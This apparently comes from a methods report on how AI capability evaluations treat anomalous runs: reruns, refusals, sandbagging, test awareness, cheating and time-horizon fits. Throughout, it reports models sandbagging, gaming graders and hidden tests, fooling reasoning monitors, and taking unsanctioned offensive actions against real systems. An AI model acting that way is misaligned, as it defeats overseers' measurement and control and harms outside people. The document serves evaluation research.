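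The effect is smaller on real tasks because agents almost always fail some and almost always complete others. Gao and colleagues gave each agent three attempts per task, so their results show how much choosing the best attempt raises the score. Kimi K2.7 Code completed 55.6% of its attempts perfectly and had at least one perfect attempt on 75% of the tasks, whereas the formula predicts 91%. For Claude Fable 5, choosing the best attempt raised the score only from 77.8% to 83.3%.

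Evaluators can reasonably report the chance of success within three attempts, here 48.8%, and it may be the more relevant number for an attacker who can try repeatedly. But they have to give every task the same number of attempts. A reader who mistakes 48.8% for the success rate of a single attempt will think the model is more than twice as reliable as it is.

### Dropped seeds

Evaluators who run a task several times can also change the result by leaving out one of the repeats, or seeds. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on a set of tasks, with six runs of each. Dropping one failed run from every task raises the average to 24%, while dropping one success from every task that has one lowers it to 9%. When successes are rare, wrongly dropping one distorts the result more than wrongly dropping a failure, because each success makes up a larger share of the evidence.

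Some evaluators drop an entire round, which is one attempt at every task. In the first version of *Accelerate Bench*, GLM-5.2 scored 19.3%, 19.9% and 14.2% in three rounds, averaging 17.8%. Dropping the last round because it looked faulty would raise the average to 19.6%. A low score alone doesn't justify dropping a round, since an agent's scores naturally vary between rounds.

The first version of *Accelerate Bench* reported the middle result of three runs for each task. Its scores measure how much faster a program became, and this choice moved the averages by about two points at most. It would distort results more on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. The middle result is a success only if at least two of the three runs succeed, so a true success rate of 20% would be reported as 10.4% on average.

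Missing runs also change how much each task counts. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of its attempts at an easy task and 10% at a hard one, and the evaluator plans six runs of each. The average should be about 45%. If four runs of the hard task crash and the evaluator pools the remaining eight runs, the expected rate is 62.5%, even if the crashes were random. Averaging within each task first, as *Async-RBench* does, brings the expected average back to 45%, although the estimate for the hard task then depends on only two runs.

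### Choosing among scaffolds

A broken scaffold can spoil every run, and the only sign may be a low score. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold, which is ordinary elicitation for a dangerous capability test. They can either try several or give a reason to expect the chosen ones to do well.

The best scaffold for one model may not suit another. In their main test, Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 63.0% of cases with its family's own scaffold and 57.5% with the shared one, while GLM-5.2 did better with the shared one, at 41.0% against 37.7%. The choice of scaffold also changed which model came first. Claude Opus 5 led Qwen3.8-Flash by 67.2% to 66.0% when each used its own scaffold, but trailed it by 63.4% to 63.9% when both used the shared one. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and a lead this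 narrow is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

Picking the highest score also tends to overstate success rates, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 20%, and the evaluator tests each in 64 runs. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the three will average about 24% if their errors are independent. METR's current method avoids this by choosing the scaffold on development tasks and measuring its performance on different ones.

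Choosing the best scaffold separately for each task can raise the score far more. If the evaluator counts a task as solved whenever any of three equally good scaffolds solves it, the model has had three attempts, and a 20% success rate can again become 48.8%. An evaluator who wants to use that figure as an upper limit should give every model the same number of scaffolds and report the number.

### What evaluation software does by default

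If evaluators don't write a rerun rule, their software's default response to errors serves as one. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that Inspect, by default, stops the whole evaluation as soon as one sample (a single test item) produces an error. Evaluators can instead allow a certain number or proportion of errors, in which case Inspect leaves the failed samples unscored and displays a warning.

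That warning appears in the terminal and in Inspect's log viewer, where a reader of the published result will not see it. With a 10% tolerance, an evaluation of 1,000 samples could finish with 100 of them unscored. The worst-case bounds on its success rate would then be 10 percentage points apart.

Inspect's default retry policy depends on which command the evaluator uses. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, Inspect does not retry individual samples by default. For sets of evaluations, UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* says that Inspect retries failed tasks up to 10 times by default, starting as soon as they fail. The score_on_error setting, described in UK AISI's *inspect ai*, controls whether a sample that ended in an error still gets a score.

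Automatic retries of this kind are much safer than rerunning low-scoring attempts, because the software responds to errors rather than wrong answers. But if an agent crashes the run itself, for example by filling the memory, an automatic retry gives it the second chance that Gao and colleagues refuse. Evaluators therefore need to check what triggered each retry, which they can do only if the software keeps a record of the failed attempt.

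Some tools let evaluators discard the record of failed runs. LangSmith, a commercial platform for testing AI applications, has an option that keeps runs with errors out of the log. LangChain's *evaluate with retry* recommends it as a convenient way to handle brief faults such as network problems. The evaluator ignores errors during the first pass, then reruns the examples that have no successful result within the same experiment. The finished log can then contain a result for every example and no sign that any had failed.

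## Refusals, low effort and other odd transcripts

A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion. It gives no evidence of what the model could do for someone who had removed the safeguard, which is often what a dangerous capability evaluation is meant to measure.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and some also use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests before the model sees them. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms, Claude Fable with strict classifiers and Claude Mythos with looser ones for approved users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside testers' experience with Fable 5 in June 2026. When the classifiers flagged a prompt, the tester got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's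 work for Fable 5's.

### Which question each treatment answers

| Treatment of refusals | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | How much can a user get done with the safeguards on? |
| Drop them | How well does the model do on requests that the safeguards let through? |
| Repeat them with the same model | How well does it do for someone who keeps asking? |
| Pass them to a fallback model | What does a customer of the whole service get? |
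| Test a version that does not refuse | What could the model do if someone removed the safeguards? |

The way refusals are counted can change a score substantially. The testing company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. Opus 4.8's answers added almost 38 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions. Excluding the refused questions would have given a score of at least 89%. None of these figures measures how well Fable 5 would have done on the questions it refused.

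Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, although the company reported refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. An average over many subjects can hide that a model refused almost every question in the subjects that matter most for safety.

The treatment of refusals matters less when they are rare. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench. The score was 85.02% with the fallback models' help and 79.03% with those 23 tasks counted as failures. Dropping the tasks would have given 86.5%.

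Safeguards are supposed to block the most dangerous tasks, so dropping refusals from a safety evaluation leaves a test made up of the milder ones. It also makes comparisons between models unfair unless the evaluator drops the same tasks for all of them. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports a separate comparison for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%.

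Repeating a refused run may produce another refusal, and repeating it until the model cooperates has much the same effect as dropping the refusals. Some refusals come partway through a run. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. Evaluators can still learn from these partial runs, for example whether the model had chosen a sensible method, even though they don't know how the run would have ended.

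A refusal rate can also change while the underlying model stays the same. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with an additional cybersecurity classifier, Mercor measured 54.8% on its software engineering benchmark, about 10 points below the June result. A score that includes refusals should therefore come with the test date and a description of the safeguards.

### Testing a version that does not refuse

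The most direct way to measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual safeguards. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, when it tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The finished model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but remained well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. A report needs both results, because the refusal is evidence about the safeguard and the helpful-only result is evidence about the danger if the safeguard fails.

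Testing a helpful-only version does not guarantee a clear answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on the same kind of test, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets.

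Turning off the classifiers is a weaker substitute for testing a helpful-only model, because the model being tested still has its harmlessness training. Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for a helpful-only model. Anthropic gives some of them a model with harmlessness training, a model without it, or both.

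An evaluator who cannot get such a version should treat refusals as unknown outcomes and report the worst-case bounds. Counting them as successes, as METR's guidelines allow, gives only the upper bound. The refusal rate is also worth reporting separately because it measures the safeguard.

### Giving up and submitting unchecked work

When a model gives up on a task with most of its token budget left, counting the run as a failure correctly describes how it performs when nobody pushes it to continue. Dropping such runs makes the model look more capable than it is, because models mostly give up on tasks that are going badly. If a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and gives up in 30, dropping the 30 raises its success rate from 20% to 29%.

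Repeating the run with a reminder of the remaining budget is more useful for safety because it shows what a persistent user could get from the model. The fair way to do this is to add the reminder to the scaffold during development and use it in every test run. A helpful-only version of the model may not help at all, since a model can give up early for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

Unchecked work needs slightly different treatment because an unchecked answer is sometimes right. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of failures in 886 sessions of internal use. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. If evaluators dropped every such run from a test, they would lose some successes as well as failures.

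The recorded score measures how reliable the model is without intervention. To learn what the model could do with more care, evaluators can add a checking step to the scaffold for all runs. If they asked it to check its work only after a wrong answer, they would give it a second attempt and tell it that the first had failed.

### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is the hardest anomaly to handle because scoring a sandbagged run as a failure treats a faked weakness as a real one. Dropping the run is little better if the model holds back mainly on dangerous tasks, and the model will probably sandbag again if the run is repeated.

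If a model is confirmed to have held back on one hacking task, its failures on similar tasks may not be genuine either, even in runs that nobody flagged. The evaluator should then report the success rate only as a lower bound on the model's ability, not an estimate of it, at least until a version trained or prompted differently has attempted the same tasks.

Evaluators look for indirect signs that a model may be hiding an ability, such as solving hard tasks but failing easier ones. They can also test their own methods, and METR suggests doing this on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the methods miss that ability, failing to find a hidden ability in a new model is weak evidence that it has none. Britain's AISI has compared ten detection methods in an auditing game.

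Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. It also found that the model was among its most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A transcript that shows no sandbagging is therefore only limited evidence that the model did not sandbag.

### When the model says it is being tested

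Transcripts increasingly include remarks that the model appears to be in a test. Anthropic found such remarks significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but saw only modest effects on the model's behaviour. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, whether or not its output mentioned the difference.

A model's remark that it is being tested is a poor reason to exclude a capability run. Knowing that a task is a test doesn't give a model the skill to complete it, and many cybersecurity tasks are obviously exercises. Excluding these runs would also leave in those where the model noticed the test but didn't say so. Failure First's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card gives a figure of about 29% for this unspoken awareness.

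If evaluators keep the score and record the remark, they can compare runs of the same task with and without the remark. A large gap in scores suggests that awareness of being tested led the model to hold back or look for shortcuts, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Rewriting the task and repeating every run would be a better test. Sometimes the fix is simple. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages had shown models a file path containing the word "benchmark". Evaluators need to be more careful when measuring whether a model behaves well, because a model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual.

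### What one institute found in 6,390 transcripts

In 2025, AISI published a detailed case study of what evaluators can miss by looking only at success rates. It had run nine models ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, 6,390 runs in all. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. The newest models from the two developers, which AISI called A and B, each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

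The team began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. Some models refused outright. Others tried for a while and then said the task was impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and stopped. The team also noted habits specific to individual models, such as repeating the same command.

They then measured the transcripts without reading them. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology for not complying, which it usually entered in the tool for submitting answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 runs.

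The team then counted how often the models used their tools. Three of developer B's models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a tool call in every message. Two of developer A's models rarely used their reasoning mode, even though the team had set it to "high". Either problem could make a model look weaker than it was.

A keyword search found one standard refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage policy warning in 31% of B5's. For behaviour with no standard wording, the team used GPT-4.1 to look for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided" in individual messages, which gave more reliable results than scanning whole transcripts. On ten unsolved tasks, three models gave up or asked for help in 20% to 60% of their messages.

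B4 never engaged with the task in at least 30% of its runs, which its success rate did not show. If we treat those outcomes as unknown, its lowest and highest possible success rates are at least 30 percentage points apart. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could do what it had not attempted. AISI did not rerun the evaluation with the refusals fixed, so nobody knows how much higher B4 would have scored.

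The review had gaps, most of which AISI pointed out. The first readers had no fixed protocol and read only failed runs. The AI scans covered a small subset and ignored the models' tool calls and hidden reasoning. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 would have cost at most about £2,100 per statement, which is affordable for an evaluation that informs a government.

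### How well human and AI reviewers agree

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of review into a general procedure. Evaluators state what they want to know, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build an automatic scanner, check it against human judgement and only then use its results. The paper's example is a bad model for studying exclusions in one respect, because it removes incomplete runs before anyone reads them.

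They demonstrated the procedure on refusals in 400 runs of a cybersecurity benchmark. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed some clear refusals, so they built an AI scanner that sorted runs into four groups: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the model avoided the task, and a persistent refusal in which it never tried.

The scanner agreed with the human labels on 99.0% of runs across the four groups. It had an F1 score of 0.998 on the simpler question of whether the model had refused at all. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that are real refusals with the share of real refusals that the scanner finds, and a perfect score is 1.

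That figure is impressive, but it comes from an easy case. One researcher supplied the human labels, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective, so the figure doesn't show whether two people would agree. The team also refined its definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the validation results. Even at 99% accuracy, a scanner would mislabel about ten runs in a thousand, which is enough to matter when a result is close to a threshold.

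Agreement can be far worse on questions of judgement, as it was between Gringras's AI grader and the two physicians. Deciding whether a model gave up or ran out of ideas also takes judgement. Dubois and colleagues recommend several human reviewers for such cases, and warn that AI graders sometimes favour longer answers or answers from models similar to themselves.

A model's reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic (2026) tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, using transcripts in which Claude models had attacked real outside systems. The monitors missed the most serious case because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its environment was simulated. A second reviewer who sees only the actions and their results would be harder to mislead.

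There are too many transcripts for human reviewers to read them all, which is why CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, used AI reviewers to look for cheating. People can still check a sample and read every case that might change the conclusion.

### Judging runs without seeing the score

Reviewers look harder at results that surprise them, so they should decide whether a run is valid without knowing its score. Dubois and colleagues similarly advise that people checking a scanner's work should not see its verdict or know what result the researchers expect.

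Evaluators can hide the result from a reviewer by cutting the transcript before the final answer and restoring the rest only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. This works well for refusals and broken tools, which reviewers can recognise from a few messages, but badly for sandbagging, because an unexpectedly low score is part of the evidence. For suspected sandbagging, one reviewer can describe the behaviour without seeing the score, and another can compare that description with the score.

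Reviewers should also read ordinary runs, chosen at random from both successes and failures. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 runs as refusals and reviewers confirm 45. If they then read 100 of the 950 unflagged runs and find three refusals, the unflagged runs probably contain about 28, and the scanner has caught only about 60% of all refusals. Ordinary runs also give reviewers a baseline. A reviewer who reads only suspicious transcripts may think that talk of giving up predicts failure, without knowing how often it also appears in successful runs.

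### When the odd transcript is the main finding

Sometimes the most important result of an evaluation is something the model did during a failed attempt. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. Nine of these were from Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, and one was from GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

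According to a reader's comment about AISI's technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any of these runs, so a table of success rates would have shown only nine ordinary failures. AISI discovered the behaviour because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

Reasonable exclusion rules could have removed all of this evidence. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's four incidents, which involved seven runs, occurred because a misconfiguration left internet access open in what the models were told was a simulation. An evaluator could rightly call such runs invalid as measurements of hacking skill, but they are still evidence of how a model behaves in a faulty environment, and real environments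 are often faulty.

The runs were also not independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a later run's success might have depended on an earlier run.

These runs are less certain evidence of what the models intended. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible. The model stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. AISI could not say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Evaluators should therefore record what the model did separately from what it said it believed.

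Such transcripts can also lead to better tests. Anthropic built a simulated exercise from the Mythos 5 incident. In the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before taking the action, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

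Evaluators should keep a separate log of safety-relevant runs, regardless of how those runs are scored. For each run, they should record the behaviour, the permissions and safeguards in force, any fault in the task, how someone noticed the problem, and whether the run counted towards the success rate. They should never delete an entry because the run was invalid. If the behaviour could affect people outside the test, evaluators should contain it and warn those people before making any decision about scoring.

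The rate of such behaviour should be calculated over every run that started, including those that crashed or that the evaluator later excluded. If the log is empty, the evaluator should also explain how they searched for incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of runs with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was not found until August.

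## Runs in which the model cheats

When a model cheats, the evaluator has a complete transcript and a high score, but doesn't know whether the model could have done the task without cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its rules. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

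CAISI explains that agents have many new ways to find unintended solutions because they can write and run code. It cites earlier METR evaluations in which models changed the scoring code or obtained the answer used to check their work.

### Where the line falls

Whether an action is cheating depends on what the test is for. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* argues that the same action can be legitimate in one test and invalid in another. Looking up a published solution is normal in software work, but it spoils a test of whether the model can devise one. In a hacking exercise, the model is supposed to break into the target, but it is cheating if it breaks into the grader.

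Small differences in the definition of cheating can change its measured rate. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Cheating rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was only 16.3% on tasks whose data contained nothing to learn, although agents often read the correct test labels and used them to compare candidate solutions. The judges had instructions not to count this as cheating in itself if the submitted solution did not use the leaked labels and scored near chance on separate data. The rate would have been much higher if reading the labels had always counted as cheating.

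### Finding and confirming suspected cases

METR has people review the runs that its searches flag. In the audit for *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each counted case against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader.

The *OWE-Bench* reviewers counted an exploit only if the agent had acted and its purpose was clear from its commands, for example if it edited the program that collects the results. They could use the agent's stated reasoning as supporting evidence but never required it, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Requiring it would have made a model that explained its actions look worse than one that did the same thing silently. The audit left out 11 borderline cases but published a list of them, so anyone who disagrees can add them back.

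The audit counted attempts to cheat even if the agent later reversed them or the environment blocked them. That is sensible for measuring how inclined a model is to cheat, but it would work poorly for scoring capability, because an agent might try to open the answer file, fail, and then solve the task properly. Evaluators therefore need to record both whether the model tried to cheat and whether its score depended on cheating.

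Undetected cheating counts as success, no matter how the evaluator treats the cases they find. If a model cheats successfully in 100 of 1,000 runs and reviewers catch 80, the other 20 inflate the success rate by up to two percentage points. A few missed cases matter far more on the longest tasks, which have few runs.

### How a time horizon is calculated

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to task length in human working time. The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

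chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the task length and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

METR uses a program to find the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty variants of one problem do not dominate the result. To get a confidence interval, METR draws random samples from its families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each sample and measures how much the estimates vary.

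Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, independently describe the same calculation and test one of its assumptions, that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but is close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. An estimate beyond the longest task assumes that this line continues where there are no data.

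### What happens when the long tasks disappear

In this invented example, a model attempts tasks of four lengths, with 12 runs at each length. It cheats in every run of the longest tasks and in no other runs.

| Human task length | Runs | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
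| 16 hours | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures and weights all runs equally, the fitted curve crosses 50% at 4.2 hours. If the evaluator drops the cheating runs, the time horizon rises to 42 hours, more than ten times the length of the longest task that remains. The table below shows how these estimates change if the model has one more or one fewer success on the four-hour tasks.

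| Treatment of the 12 cheating runs | 8 successes at 4 hours | 9 successes at 4 hours | 10 successes at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3.7 hours | 4.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Drop | 12 hours | 42 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Count as successes | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

In the remaining 36 runs, the model does not fail more than half the time at any task length, so the program has to extend the curve until it reaches 50%. With nine successes at four hours, the fitted odds of success at that length are about 2.9 to 1, and they fall by 47% each time the task length quadruples. The odds become even after 1.7 of these steps, at 4 × 4^1.7, or 42 hours. One more success raises the odds at four hours to 4.5 to 1 and makes them fall by only 30% per step. The curve then needs 4.2 steps to reach 50%, and the estimate rises to 1,400 hours.

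When the cheating runs count as successes, the model does better on 16-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks. The fitted curve slopes slightly upward and never falls to 50%, so there is no time horizon to report.

A small part of the task set can also greatly affect METR's real estimates. METR found that leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop was mostly because the model had done very well on a few long research tasks, apparently without cheating.

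One remedy is to assume that the odds of success fall with task length at the same rate for every model. Suppose results from other models show that the odds fall by 55% with each fourfold increase in length. With the cheating runs dropped, the three estimates in the invented example become 15, 21 and 31 hours, a much narrower range. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. However, a shared slope replaces the missing evidence with evidence about other models, which helps little if the new model is unusual.

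### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
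| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, the same problem as in the invented example. The suite already had few long tasks, with only five of the 228 taking a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR says that none takes more than 30 hours. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are therefore for tasks far longer than any the model attempted.

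The 11.3-hour figure is within the range that METR's tasks can measure, but METR did not trust it either. It is accurate only if GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed the tasks on which it cheated, and the runs provide no evidence of that. The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and the results of runs, but not for the possibility that this assumption is wrong or that reviewers missed some of the cheating.

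The 11.3-hour figure looks low next to those of other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. If the figure is accurate, OpenAI's newest and most capable model is no better at long software tasks than a rival that METR had measured four months earlier. That is possible, but a scoring rule that penalises frequent cheating could also produce a figure this low.

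METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. On that basis, METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a successful measurement would have provided. METR's summary does not identify the benchmarks, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model had cheated on those too. The trend usually predicts the next model's ability well, but it would miss a sudden jump, which is one of the things an outside evaluation is supposed to detect.

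METR also treated the cheating as a finding about the model's behaviour. It was reassured that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had reported other incidents, because more serious misbehaviour would probably have been noticed too. It added that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in a future model could be a bad sign, since the model might have learned to hide it. The same caution applies to scores, because an evaluator who finds almost no cheating may have a more reliable measurement or a model that hides its cheating better.

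### A smaller gap for GPT-5.4

How evaluators scored cheating had already changed the ranking of models in the spring. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours, ranked above GPT-5.4 only if cheating counted as failure.

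These figures may be unreliable because the article is labeled "AI-Generated", takes its numbers from an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work by itself. METR did add GPT-5.4 to its published measurements on April 10, 2026, so the article at least concerns a real evaluation.

If the figures are right, counting cheating as success made GPT-5.4's estimate 2.3 times as long and GPT-5.6 Sol's at least 24 times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated more often, or on longer tasks. The test itself probably also explains part of the difference, because both of GPT-5.4's estimates were within the range that METR considers measurable, while GPT-5.6 Sol's higher estimate was far outside it.

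### The case for counting cheating as failure

Counting cheating as failure gives a model credit only for what it has shown it can do by permitted means. It is also practical, since every task stays in the calculation and the curve has data for the longest tasks. It is the right choice for a company deciding whether to give an agent real work, because a customer has no use for software that passes its tests because the agent tampered with them.

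Counting cheating runs as failures can hide an ability in a dangerous capability evaluation. A model that finds a shortcut in the first ten minutes has no need to spend hours on the honest solution, so a failure may only mean that a shortcut was available. The rule also lowers the scores of models that are good at finding shortcuts, which may well be the more capable ones. A developer could benefit if a model's cheating pushed the official estimate below a safety threshold.

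Counting cheating runs as failures gives a lower limit on a plain success rate, provided that reviewers caught all the cheating, but it may not give one on a time horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. An evaluator who changes a cheating run on a five-minute task from a success to a failure could therefore raise the time horizon. Fixing the curve's slope in advance for every model would prevent this.

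### The case for counting it as success

One argument for counting cheating as success is that the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on the model's ability can assume that it would have done so in every run where it cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that limit was so high that it ruled out almost no level of ability.

Extracting hidden source code from a computer shows skill at finding weaknesses, but it should not count as evidence that the model can build a large piece of software. Others may argue that the exploit is a skill in its own right. It is close to what an intruder does, and someone worried about cyberattacks should want to know that a model can do it.

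The exploit may also be much easier than the task. If the model finds the answers to a 20-hour task with a trick that would take a person 20 minutes, counting the run as a success credits the model with 20 hours of work. An evaluator could instead record the trick as a separate hacking task and time people attempting it, so that the model is credited with 20 minutes of work.

### The case for leaving it out

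Evaluators can leave out cheating runs in good faith, because they do not know what the model would have done without cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) excludes such runs from its "hack-free win rate" for agents playing text-based games. This rate is the share of games the agent wins among those in which it does not cheat, and the paper describes it as a measure of the agent's ability to solve a task without hacking.

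That description holds only if the model cheats about as often in games it would otherwise lose as in games it would win. Suppose an agent playing honestly would win 90% of 50 easy games and 20% of 50 hard ones, or 55% overall. It cheats in 10% of the easy games and 80% of the hard ones, and wins whenever it cheats. That leaves 45 easy games and 10 hard ones without cheating, and the agent can expect to win about 77% of them. Counting the cheats as failures would give a win rate of about 43%, and counting them as successes about 88%. All three figures are wrong because none includes how the agent would have done in the other 45 games if it had played honestly.

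The distortion is smaller if the evaluator calculates separate rates for the easy and hard games and then averages the two. That would recover the 55% in this example, though the rate for hard games would depend on only ten games. This method fails when the model cheats in every run of the hardest tasks, because the evaluator then has no runs left from which to calculate a rate for those tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that agents often start cheating only after playing several games in one continuous session. An agent may therefore play a game without cheating but still benefit from something it learned by cheating earlier. METR's runs are independent, which largely avoids this problem, but it can arise in evaluations where runs share memory or a machine.

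### Repairing the task and rerunning it

All three treatments substitute a guess for missing evidence. The evaluator can instead collect that evidence by closing the loophole and rerunning the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* proposes comparing the score obtained through the shortcut with the score on the same task without it. If a model succeeds in 90% of runs with the loophole open and 30% with it closed, the 30% is the better estimate of its ability, and the 60-point gap measures how much the loophole inflated the first score.

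Evaluators should rerun every attempt at the repaired task, including the honest ones. If a model cheats mainly when it would otherwise fail, replacing only the cheating runs inflates its score, just as rerunning only failures would. A repair can accidentally make the task harder, for instance by blocking a file that an honest solution needs, so evaluators should first confirm that a known correct solution still works.

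Changing the instructions takes less work than changing the task. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, and a small experiment supports this. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task about speeding up AI training. Clarifying the instructions did not reduce the cheating, but describing the situation more fully cut it to three runs in ten. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment tested only one model on one task and used another language model as the judge.

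In the larger test in *BAITBENCH*, however, prompts that stressed the importance of a valid result did not reliably reduce cheating. An evaluator who relies on rewording will therefore often still have some cheating runs to score, and should test several wordings on development tasks before choosing one for the final runs.

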